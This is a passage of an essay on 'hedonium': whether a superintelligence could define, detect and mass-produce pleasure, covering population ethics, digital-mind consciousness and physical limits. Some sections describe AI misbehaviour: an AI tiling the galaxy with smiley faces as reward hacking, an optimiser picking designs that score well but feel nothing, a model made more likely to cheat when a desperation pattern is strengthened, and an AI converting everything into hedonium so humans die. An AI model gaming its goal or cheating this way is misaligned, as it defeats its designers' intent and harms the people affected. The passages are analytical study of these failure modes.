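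The result reverses if a is 1 or less, and the best universe would contain a single giant mind. Each extra unit of pleasure then takes no more resources than the last, while every new mind uses another fixed amount. With a at 1, one mind with all the resources has a pleasure of 796, while two minds that share them have a total of 792. With a at 0.5, one mind has 796², or about 634,000, and two have a total of only about 314,000.

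### The crowd and the monster

Each outcome resembles a famous objection to utilitarianism. The outcome with many mild minds resembles the repugnant conclusion, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit named in 1984. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though everybody in it has a life barely worth living. According to the Oxford blog post *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, a central question of population ethics is whether there is a satisfactory way to avoid this conclusion.

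Parfit's repugnant conclusion is about which populations would be better if they existed. The cost model adds a reason why a civilisation with fixed resources might choose one of them. But the chosen minds need not be near the point where life is barely worth living, since if every mind needs a lot of resources however happy it is, the best minds to create are very happy. A life can contain very little pleasure either because the pleasure is faint or because the life is short. A mind that felt a second of ecstasy and then stopped would have had less pleasure over its life than a person who spent 80 years in mild contentment. Hedonium that lasted only a second would therefore be a repugnant conclusion, even though every moment of it was ecstatic.

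The giant mind is a version of Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from resources than other people lose that the total view seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to it. Parfit replied that we can't really imagine such a life. In a passage quoted in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021), he suggests that a life a million times as good as the luckiest human's would be as far above ours as ours is above a contented oyster's. That may weaken our reaction to the example, but our failure to imagine such a mind doesn't show that nobody could build it.

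Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, replace the insulting word "monster" with "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They think digital minds could achieve this by living on much less energy, thinking faster, escaping the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasures, or feeling kinds of bliss that no human brain can produce. For example, if the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. Even if attention limits how intense a pleasure can be, they suggest that a larger mind might be more conscious, and so contain more bliss of the same intensity. It isn't obvious how that mind would differ from many small ones that each felt bliss of that intensity.

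Their first route to super-beneficiaries is that software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this conflates having many minds with having super-beneficiaries, since a trillion digital minds might collectively have much stronger claims than humanity even though none of them was a super-beneficiary. The objection is fair, but on the total view the distinction makes no difference to the humans who lose their resources, because a huge population can have as strong a claim as a utility monster. Parfit pointed out that large numbers can have the same effect as an unimaginably good life.

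*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts on digital minds, AI and related fields, found more support for welfare coming from many minds than from a few with enormous capacities, at least at first. The median expert thought that digital minds' collective capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first such mind. Most doubted that individuals with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. However, the experts were forecasting early commercial systems, which nobody expects to have the best possible design for pleasure.

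How much a monster takes from everyone else depends on how much pleasure it gains from each extra unit of resources, compared with what they would gain. Barta distinguishes a universal monster, which always gains more from the next unit than anyone else would, from milder kinds. Suppose that a human gets 10√x units of pleasure from x units of resources, so the next unit adds about 5/√x. A monster that gains 0.5 from every unit gains less than a human with few resources would. Total pleasure is then greatest when each human gets 100 units, at which point the next unit would add only 0.5, and the monster gets the rest. If the monster gains 5 from every unit, each human gets only 1 unit. Barta finds some inequality of this kind acceptable, as when a hospital spends more on a dying patient than on someone with a minor injury, but not a monster that leaves everyone else with nothing.

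Which minds are best depends on the rule for adding up pleasure. On the average view, the best outcome in the table is the single mind with 28.2 units, even though its last units of pleasure took extremely large amounts of resources to produce. The average view therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion by ranking this one mind above a hundred happy ones. As Barta notes, it doesn't avoid the utility monster. If the number of people is fixed, whatever increases their total pleasure also increases their average.

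A critical level gives an intermediate result. At a level of 1.5, the best choice in the table is 40 minds with a pleasure of 4 each, while a universe with the 160 faintest minds is worse than an empty one. In general, when a is 2 and the critical level is c, the best pleasure per mind is c + √(c² + f). If the critical level applies to whole lives, though, even intense hedonium can fall below it. Forethought points out that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on such a view.

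Unlike the total view, the average and critical-level views also depend on how we divide experience into lives. If a mind loses its memory every few seconds for a century, the total pleasure is the same whether we count one long life or a billion short ones. But on the critical-level view, we subtract the critical level once for the long life and a billion times for the short ones. On that view, an engineer might be able to turn a very bad outcome into a very good one just by letting the mind keep a few memories.

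### Whether the best experiences are far better than the rest

Forethought argues that different ways of using the same resources would probably yield enormously different amounts of pleasure. The total view is what Forethought calls a linear view, on which the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used. On such a view, each parcel of resources contributes independently, so some way of arranging a parcel must be the most efficient, and the best universe repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

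If value per unit of resources is heavy-tailed, meaning a few arrangements are many times better than nearly all the others, then choosing even the second-best design could lose much of the possible value. Suppose the best design yields 100 units of pleasure per joule, the second best 40, and most others less than 1. A civilisation that filled the universe with the second-best design would lose 60% of the possible value, and one that chose a typical design would lose over 99%.

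Forethought notes, among other evidence, that wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are all heavy-tailed. It also quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who said that one might trade ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Forethought doubts that either man would have made the trade.

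In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. For a 2019 survey, they paid people $1.75 each on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to describe the most intense pleasures and pains of their lives. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses because they seemed to come from bots or people who weren't trying. For both pleasure and pain, the median person said that their most intense experience was twice as intense as their second most intense. If the steps further down were similar, about six or seven of them would span a hundredfold range.

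One comparison between two memories is weak evidence for this. The respondents also rated their experiences on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median ratings for their two most intense pleasures were 9.6 and 8.5, which differ by far less than a factor of two. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people compress their most intense experiences together at the top of such scales. The mismatch could also mean that people have no consistent way to put numbers on intense pleasure. Of the 77 people who gave a clear ratio for pleasure, 13 had rated their second most intense pleasure above their most intense one.

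The researchers also simulated people recalling their two most intense experiences, and a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences matched the answers better than a bell curve did. But wild guessing could produce the same pattern. If some people say "ten times" when they mean "a lot", the ratios will be spread out even if the feelings aren't.

The survey also measured the intensity of pleasure but not the energy needed to produce it. For human experiences, this may matter less than it seems. Most of the brain's energy use is fixed at roughly 20 watts whether its owner is bored or overjoyed, so a pleasure that is twice as intense gives nearly twice as much pleasure per joule. The most efficient human-like mind would therefore be a very happy one. We can't infer from this what happens beyond the human range, where the rising energy requirements Trammell describes might begin, or in a mind engineered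 to avoid most of this fixed energy use.

Forethought also argues, without relying on the survey, that someone who only suspects value is heavy-tailed should still treat it as heavy-tailed when averaging over their uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that some design is a thousand times as good as an ordinary one, its expected value is at least a hundred times that of the ordinary one. This is a good reason to search for such a design before using up the universe's resources, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

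### Fast minds and slow minds

A builder also has to choose how fast the minds run. The formula for total value adds up valence over time, but a minute by the clock can feel much longer or shorter. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes that small animals with fast metabolisms, or future digital people, might experience time very differently from us. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether clock time or felt time determines the value of an experience.

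Shulman and Bostrom favour measuring how long happiness lasts in felt time. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so they say a digital mind could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a person. If it experienced a thousand years of life in one calendar year, they would count its happiness as lasting a thousand years.

A faster mind then has more pleasure per second, but not necessarily more per joule, because it also does more computation per second. Shulman and Bostrom expect costs to rise roughly in line with speed at first, and then more steeply as speeds approach the limits of technology. Suppose that running a mind at s times human speed takes 4 + s² watts. This is the earlier model with speed in place of pleasure, so felt time per joule is highest at twice human speed, where it is 0.25 seconds. At 1,000 times human speed, it is only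 about 0.001 seconds. A builder with limited energy and plenty of time should therefore run minds fairly slowly, and speed them up only if there is a deadline.

If clock time counted instead, the builder should slow the minds down as far as possible. At a millionth of its usual speed, a mind would take over eleven days to feel one second of bliss. On the clock view, that second would be worth a million times as much as before, although the mind would notice no difference. Slowing down a mind in agony would likewise make its agony a million times worse. Both results are hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer felt time.

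But felt time can mean either how much experience a mind goes through or how long that experience seems to last. The two differ even in humans, since a dull lecture seems to drag and a good party seems to be over quickly. If pleasure were measured by how long it seemed to last, a party would be worth less because the fun made it seem shorter. An engineer could also give a mind one second of bliss together with a vivid impression that it had lasted for a thousand years. Hedonists who don't think that second should count as a thousand years of bliss should measure how much experience the mind goes through.

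## Whether a superintelligence could identify and produce pleasure

All these totals depend on the builder knowing which machines feel pleasure, and how much. A superintelligence trying to fill the universe with pleasure would first have to define pleasure and work out how to detect it. It could then look for the design that produces the most pleasure per joule, and build it across as many galaxies as it could reach. If it got the first two steps wrong, it could produce nothing of value even if it did the other two perfectly.

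### Smiles and other proxies

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed an AI that would recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and learn to promote it. Yudkowsky describes the dispute that followed in *Magical Categories*. He had objected that such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would "certainly not be fooled" by the smiley faces. He added that he had since moved beyond hard-wired recognition.

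A superintelligence could surely tell a smiley face from a person, as Hibbard says, but it could recognise the difference without caring about it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considers an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI would know that we wanted people to be happy, but its goal would still be to make them smile, and it might do so by acting directly on their facial muscles.

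Testing might not reveal the problem. In a scenario from Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), programmers show an AI examples of happy, smiling people and label them as valuable. At first the AI can get smiles only by making people smile, so the method seems to work. Once the AI can rearrange matter molecule by molecule, it makes smiley faces instead. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) relates this story to reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to get a high reward without achieving what its designers intended.

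An AI that learned its goals from human language should be better at identifying pleasure than one that counts smiles, since language models can already explain why a smiley face isn't happy. But hedonists need to know which processes in a happy brain make it happy, and people haven't settled that question.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that tries to fill the universe with hedonium, relying on its own definition of pleasure. To save resources, it leaves out everything that definition doesn't require. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, without memory, perception, language or planning. It might simulate that circuitry coarsely, ignoring individual neurons, or replace common calculations with a table of stored answers. It might also let many minds share most of their machinery, which would make it unclear how many experiences there are. These shortcuts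 could vastly increase the total pleasure if the definition is right, but if it is wrong, the AI could remove something essential and fill the universe with unconscious computations that have no value.

Suppose a whole mind uses 20 watts, including 1 watt for its reward circuitry. Suppose also that the AI gives a score of 10 to any system whose reward circuitry is fully active, but that this activity feels good only if the circuitry works together with other machinery that uses at least 4 watts.

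| Design | Watts per mind | AI's score per 100 watts | Actual pleasure per 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mind | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| No language or long-term memory | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| No planning or detailed perception either | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Reward circuitry alone | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

The first two rounds of cuts are improvements, and the AI couldn't tell from them that the next cut would remove all the pleasure. The AI would also have removed language long before then, so the minds couldn't report that anything had gone wrong.

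A more thorough search can make an AI more likely to choose a design that scores well but feels nothing. Suppose one design in a million feels nothing but scores higher than any design that does feel pleasure. An AI that tried ten designs would almost certainly miss these fakes. An AI that tried a billion would find about a thousand of them and choose one, because it chooses whatever scores highest.

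An AI that was unsure of its definition of pleasure would be safer. If it thought there was a 10% chance that reward circuitry alone felt as good as a whole mind, it would expect 100 units of pleasure from 100 watts of bare circuits. With the same power, the 5-watt design would produce 200 units for certain. The AI should switch to bare circuits only if it thought the chance was above 20%. So hedonists have a reason to build richer minds if they aren't sure that the simplest ones feel pleasure.

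### Whether the goal is well defined

Caution helps only if there is a right definition to find. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it learns enough about human consciousness to conclude that souls don't exist, so its goal turns out to be undefined. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal we define using our current understanding of the world. Words such as "good" and "happy" come from evolved creatures, so he sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could define them rigorously.

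Only physical quantities, such as entropy or the universe's computing capacity, would certainly stay well defined as goals, but we have no reason to want to maximise them. Tegmark suggests that the amount of consciousness might also be definable, if it corresponds to what the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi calls integrated information. But he doubts that ten billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than nine billion happy ones.

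Hedonism avoids one of Tegmark's difficulties. He says a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, but there may be no end of time. The formula for total value adds up pleasure over all times, so it doesn't need to specify a final arrangement, provided that the sum is finite.

Tegmark also worries that an AI would have to assign a value to more than a googolplex of possible arrangements of particles. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly argues that nobody can specify a complete utility function, because no physical computer could evaluate every possibility. But a rule can cover cases that nobody has listed. A thermometer works on soups that no physicist has considered, and people measured temperature long before they knew that it reflects the motion of molecules. If pleasure is a real property like temperature,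 scientists could discover what hedonists have been referring to all along. But a superintelligence would have nothing to maximise if pleasure, like the soul, turned out not to exist.

### What valence might be

The evidence about pleasure comes from people's reports and the behaviour of people and other animals. Researchers can look for what accompanies pleasure in the brain and try to produce it. The opioid injections that made rats lick their lips more at sugar are strong evidence about how to increase pleasure in a rat. They don't show whether the injected regions would feel anything on their own, or which of those regions' properties an engineer would have to reproduce in silicon.

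More general theories are meant to explain what pleasure is in any system. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) presents a mathematical model of a conscious machine, in which many processors compete to broadcast information to all the others. It hypothesises that such a machine, if built to keep itself in balance, will feel pleasure in pursuing and achieving that balance. This fits the pleasure of warming up on a cold day, but less obviously the pleasure of music. If the hypothesis is true, the happy machine that needs the fewest resources might be one whose balance is very easy to maintain.

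*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) goes further and gives a formula. An agent's happiness at each step is the difference between how well things turned out and how well it expected them to turn out:

happiness = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here r is the reward, V is the agent's estimate of the rewards a situation will lead to, and γ is how much the agent discounts them. The definition fits the finding that surprises affect people's moods, and the paper draws on data from Rutledge's smartphone experiment.

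The formula would be a disastrous goal to give a maximiser. A few lines of code could give a program a reward of 1 at every step while keeping V, its estimate of future reward, permanently at 0, so its happiness would always be 1. Raising the reward to a billion would make the program a billion times happier by this measure without changing what it does. The formula therefore needs an account of which programs have feelings and a way to compare rewards between programs. The paper describes its theory as very preliminary, and the theory was meant to help people avoid mistreating algorithms, not to specify how to make hedonium.

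The Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for mathematical descriptions of experience, favours a symmetry theory that its co-founder Michael Johnson proposed in 2016. Johnson assumes that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object with exactly the same structure. An object is symmetrical if it stays the same under some transformation, as a square does when you turn it by 90 degrees. The theory is that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. On this view, the brain's so-called pleasure centres make activity elsewhere in the brain more or less harmonious. Copying them alone would not be enough to produce pleasure, because the activity they adjust would be missing.

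The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. People tend to enjoy consonant chords and symmetrical patterns, but these are symmetries in what people hear or see, not in the experience itself. A pleasant experience of an irregular coastline could also have a symmetrical structure. Johnson proposed more direct tests. If the theory is right, pleasant brain states should be easier to compress as data than unpleasant ones, and stimulating the brain or the vagus nerve in consonant patterns should feel better than stimulating it in dissonant ones. Positive results would support a link between harmony and pleasure in humans, but not yet the claim that pleasure consists of symmetry.

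Even if the theory is right, an AI that maximised symmetry might make something like perfect crystals, which would feel nothing. If consciousness depends on integrated information, it requires a complexity that a fully symmetrical system doesn't have. As an illustration, suppose that a system's symmetry is s, from 0 to 1, its valence equals s, and its amount of consciousness equals 1 − s. Its total pleasure is then s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.5 and falls to zero at s = 1.

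### Whether a loop can be happy

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that hedonium might fail for a different reason. He starts with the crudest possible design, a program that sets a variable called My_happiness to its maximum and repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" forever. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, a universe full of such programs would become a universe of suffering. But a change in English can't make a program suffer, so the program can't have been happy in the first place.

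Armstrong holds that a mind's symbols have meaning only if they correspond to the world around it. He compares Napoleon at Waterloo with computer versions of Napoleon that fight a real or simulated battle, and with a brain that forms by chance from particles and briefly goes through the same states. Napoleon and the computer versions can make predictions and check them. The chance brain is thinking about a battle that isn't there, so Armstrong denies that it understands anything, even though its internal processes are the same.

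This creates problems for repeating loops. A mind that enjoys a memory must be able to store and retrieve memories, or "memory" is only a label in its code. A mind that expects something should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, but in an identical loop its expectations always come true or always fail. And if part of a mind's happiness is feeling free to explore, it needs space to explore, but hedonium would fill all the available space with copies. Armstrong concludes that a happy mind needs a rich enough environment and a lot of internal complexity. He probably wouldn't object to creating vast numbers of such agents and making them as happy as possible, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the best word for them.

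Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI, replied that this would only limit how densely pleasure could be packed into the universe. He also saw no obvious reason why a happy mind would need to be as complex as a human's, since an animal might be just as happy. His first point is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Armstrong has shown that a pleasure-filled universe is impossible. *Superintelligence* estimates that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives are at stake. If each happy mind needed a thousand times the resources of one of those lives, there would still be room for 10⁵⁵. But if every happy mind needs memories, working expectations and a world to explore, the most efficient design might look much more like a rich life than a simple loop.

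Armstrong's argument is less convincing for pain. If the chance brain went through the same states as the brain of a soldier with a shattered leg, it would probably feel something, even though it had no leg. People can also be terrified in dreams, while largely disconnected from their surroundings. If pleasure is a felt quality, it may not need to refer to anything. The argument is stronger if pleasure is a kind of wanting or liking, because a mind has to want or like something.

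Even if feelings don't have to refer to anything, it would also be hard to tell whether an isolated loop's state was good or bad. We can usually tell with an animal because it tries to prolong the state or escape from it. An isolated loop can do neither, so an engineer would have to infer the sign of its valence entirely from theory. An engineer who got the sign wrong would produce dolorium, which would be worse than producing unconscious hedonium.

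### Computers and living brains

Armstrong and Sotala both allow that a program could have experiences. Many philosophers and AI researchers think the right computation is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or silicon chips carry it out. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended this view by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons, one at a time, with chips that send the same signals. The person's behaviour wouldn't change, so if their happiness faded during the operation, they would still sincerely report that it was as strong as ever. Chalmers finds that implausible. The argument doesn't show that every program that imitates a happy person is happy, because the chips reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as the person's behaviour.

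Pearce denies that computation is enough to produce experience. Someone watching a sunset has a single experience that contains the orange, the warmth and the sound of waves. Pearce thinks this "phenomenal binding" occurs only in animal nervous systems and that classical physics can't explain it. In his 2026 manifesto, he calls digital AI "zombie" intelligence, and doesn't expect it to become conscious as it grows more capable. He expects full superintelligences to be our descendants, with rewritten genes and implanted chips.

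Pearce proposes that quantum effects in the brain explain binding. A standard objection is that, according to a calculation from 2000, quantum superpositions of neurons would last less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce accepts that the states are extremely brief but thinks they could still make up our experience, and that sufficiently precise experiments could test this. Until somebody runs them, his theory has much less support than the finding that consciousness depends on how neurons signal to each other, though no other explanation of binding is generally accepted either.

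Under integrated information theory, an intermediate view, consciousness depends on the physical network of causes inside a machine. A conventional computer might therefore have almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain, while a chip with different wiring could have a lot. If this theory is true, a superintelligence could still build electronic hedonium, but would have to choose the hardware as carefully as the program. If Pearce is right, it would have to grow hedonium from something like living tissue.

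### Looking for pleasure in present AI systems

Researchers have started looking for signs of experience in existing AI. In 2023, a group led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long drew up a list of indicators by working out which computational properties scientific theories of consciousness require. Researchers can then check whether a system has those properties. One theory, for example, requires a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts information to many specialised parts of the system. The group found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. A larger group developed the method in a 2025 paper. The method assumes that computation can be enough for consciousness, so it can't settle the dispute with Pearce. A system could also have every property on the list without feeling good or bad.

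*AI Wellbeing* (2025) asks whether language agents, which combine a language model with components such as memory and planning, are capable of pleasure. It concludes that they probably aren't if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, or a dimension of experience comparable to loudness. Theories that explain pleasure through attitudes make it more plausible that they are, especially for what philosophers call propositional pleasure, such as being pleased that a shop is open. The answer therefore depends at least as much on the theory of pleasure as on facts about the software.

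*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues asked language models to play a simple game for points. They told the models that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain, or that another option would give them pleasure. Researchers use similar trade-offs to study animals. Hermit crabs, for example, are less likely to abandon a shell during electric shocks if it is a kind they prefer. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose points until the stated pain or pleasure passed a certain intensity, then mostly switched. Others avoided any pain, however mild. But the models were trained on many descriptions of people avoiding pain, so unlike crabs, they could have learned this behaviour from text without feeling anything.

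Trade-offs that concern AI systems in particular are harder to explain as imitation. *Beyond Mimicry* gave eight models choices that involved things such as deletion, reduced computing power and leisure time. It found coherent preferences in only five of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type, and no trade-off at all in 26. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung had somewhat better results in 2025, when they found that the topics models said they preferred often matched the ones they chose in a virtual environment. But trivial changes to the wording of questions about wellbeing changed the models' answers, and Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether they measured welfare at all.

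In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of activity that represents a concept in a model, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported one when none had been added. So a model's statements about itself can sometimes depend on what is happening inside it, but not reliably enough to show that a model is happy because it says so.

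In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal patterns for many emotion concepts, and that these patterns affect what it does. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on a task. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that the model feels anything. An engineer could presumably strengthen a pattern for joy in the same way, but someone who filled the universe with that pattern might create no more pleasure than if they had filled it with smiley faces.

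Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts in early 2025 when computers would first have subjective experience. The question covered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were:

| Forecast | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Somebody will create one eventually | 73% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |
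| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |

The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but that the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning. They disagreed about whether those minds' lives would be good on the whole, but leaned slightly towards thinking they would be. Some expected designers to make the minds happy, while others feared neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training.

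Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. But they cite a larger survey, by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of subjective experience. The agreement makes this bias less worrying, but none of the people surveyed had a way to detect experience in a machine, so their forecasts are partly guesses about philosophy.

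### Building it across space

Even if a superintelligence had the right design, physics would limit how much pleasure it could produce, because minds need energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (about 300 K), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 10¹⁷ operations per second that Bostrom assumed for a human mind erased one bit, the mind would need at least about 0.3 milliwatts, around 70,000 times less than a human brain uses. The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts could then run about 10³⁰ such minds, compared with 2 × 10²⁵ living brains. The total could therefore depend heavily on how the dispute over substrate is resolved.

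Colder computers can do more with each joule, but they need much more surface to get rid of their heat. At 300 K, a shell around the Sun would need a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to radiate away all the Sun's energy. At 30 K, each joule could erase ten times as many bits, but the shell would have to be a hundred times wider, extending far beyond Neptune. Reversible computers could in principle get round the limit on bits erased per joule by not erasing information, though they would still have to erase some to correct errors. A civilisation could also save its energy for trillions of years, until the universe is much colder.

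The speed of light limits how large a single mind can be. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth, but 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. The cost model implied that the best universe would contain one giant mind if each extra unit of pleasure took no more resources to produce than the last. But a mind the size of a galaxy could have only a few unified thoughts in a million years. Small minds don't have this problem, since they don't need to communicate with each other to feel bliss.

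Cosmic expansion limits how far the builder can spread. Pearce's limit, the Local Supercluster, seems too pessimistic for very fast probes. Bostrom estimates in his book that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, 600,000 times as many as he assumed for the Virgo Supercluster. At 99% of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10²⁰.

These limits leave plenty of time to study pleasure first. A probe leaving today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. Measured in today's distances, that radius shrinks by about one light year per year, so the reachable volume falls by about one part in five billion each year. A million years of research would therefore lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. If the research raised the chance of getting the definition right from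 50% to 51%, the expected gain would be about a hundred times the loss. Bostrom's figures for delay suggest that the absolute losses would still be astronomical, but they are tiny compared with the risk of filling everything with the wrong thing.

The builder might reduce even this loss by immediately sending probes programmed to gather resources and wait for instructions. That wouldn't work everywhere, because a probe launched today could reach some distant galaxies that a message sent a billion years later could not. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, since a probe on the far side of our own galaxy could make worthless hedonium for tens of thousands of years before news of the error arrived.

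### What more intelligence could settle

A superintelligence should be far better than us at most of the work of identifying and producing pleasure. It could map every process in a happy brain, test which ones make people feel better, and search for machines that produce pleasure efficiently. It might also develop a theory of consciousness far more advanced than ours. None of these tasks seems beyond a sufficiently capable scientist.

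Even so, a superintelligence might be unable to establish some facts, such as whether reward circuitry feels good by itself or only when it is connected to a memory. Both hypotheses fit everything humans have reported, because anybody who can report a pleasure can remember it for at least a moment. A superintelligence could connect an isolated circuit to a volunteer's brain and ask how it feels, but the circuit would then no longer be isolated. It might prefer the simpler hypothesis, as scientists often do, but it couldn't check the result as it could check a new drug.

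Some questions about a machine's pleasure may also have no factual answer. People developed the word "pleasure" for themselves and other animals, and there may be no fact about whether it applies to a machine that shares half the relevant features. Asking whether such a machine is happy might be like asking whether a virus is alive. Someone who knows exactly what a virus does isn't missing a further fact about it. There may likewise be no fact about how many units of pleasure an alien kind of bliss contains. The Global Priorities Institute raises the related question of whether two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, the builder would have to define another quantity before adding anything up.

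People who think consciousness is a basic feature of the world, with its own precise laws, will expect these questions to have answers. Illusionists, who think our sense of having inner experience is an illusion created by the brain, are more likely to expect many borderline cases. If the illusionists are right, an instruction to maximise pleasure would be incomplete, and two superintelligences with the same complete knowledge of physics and brains could follow it by building different universes. They could partly avoid this by making only minds that count as happy on every reasonable definition, such as detailed simulations of blissful people. In the earlier table, that would mean accepting 50 units of pleasure per 100 watts when a less cautious builder might claim 1,000.

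## How rival ideals could share the universe

Even if a superintelligence solved these problems and could make any kind of mind its builders asked for, the builders would still disagree about what to ask for. Hedonists and pluralists would each see most of the other's ideal universe as wasted. But the reachable universe is so large that both sides might get nearly everything they want, provided at least one of them doesn't want all of it.

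### Fussy and easygoing views

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought measure futures on a scale where human extinction is worth 0 and the best future we could feasibly reach is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts so few futures as mostly great that we would be very unlikely to reach one without deliberately aiming for the best outcome, and "easygoing" if we could easily reach one without trying. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. Many people would think that such a world had most of what matters. But if it occupied only our solar system,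 a hedonistic utilitarian would have to say that it had almost none of the possible value, because on the total view value grows in proportion to the amount of happiness, and there are around 10²² other stars to use.

Every linear view is fussy in this way. It requires nearly all the reachable resources, and probably also one very specific use of them, if the best uses are far better than the rest. So an easygoing view needs a limit on how much value there can be. Suppose that g flourishing star systems are worth g/(g + 1), and that b star systems full of suffering are worth −b/(b + 1). The result depends on whether we apply the limit to the good and the bad separately, or first subtract the bad from the good:

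| Future | Linear view | Limit applied separately | Limit applied after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flourishing star system | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten flourishing star systems | 10⁻²¹ | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10²² flourishing star systems and three full of suffering | almost 1 | 0.25 | almost 1 |

Applying the limit to goods and bads separately is fussy too, because three bad star systems among 10²² are enough to ruin the future. Subtracting the bads from the goods first is easygoing, but has a strange result. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled a million galaxies of flourishing, the future would be as bad as extinction, and one more happy star system would raise its value to 0.5. The limit might instead apply to the value of the whole universe, including any aliens. Our share of that would be so small that each extra galaxy we filled would add about as much as the last,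 so the view would be linear in practice.

Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy. But that conclusion is about theories, and people can have easygoing preferences without a theory behind them. Someone who would be delighted with a common-sense utopia may never have thought about how to add up value across galaxies. That person would be an ideal trading partner for a hedonist.

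### Keeping the Milky Way

Bostrom suggests one way to share the universe in *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI whose goal is to do what is morally right, and which finds that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. It would convert everything it could reach into hedonium, and we would probably all die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggests letting the AI convert everything except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way (quoted in Häggström 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends II*). Humans and animals could thrive there for billions of years, and the AI could still create nearly all the possible hedonium.

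Bostrom mentions a hundred billion galaxies outside the preserve, but Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that we could only ever affect about 20 billion, less than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe. The hedonist would therefore give up one galaxy in 20 billion. The Milky Way's share of the energy is larger, because it is brighter than most galaxies. By Ord's figures, its stars give out 4 × 10³⁷ watts, about a billionth of the 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts from all the reachable galaxies together. If spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, and the preserve's share would rise to about a millionth.

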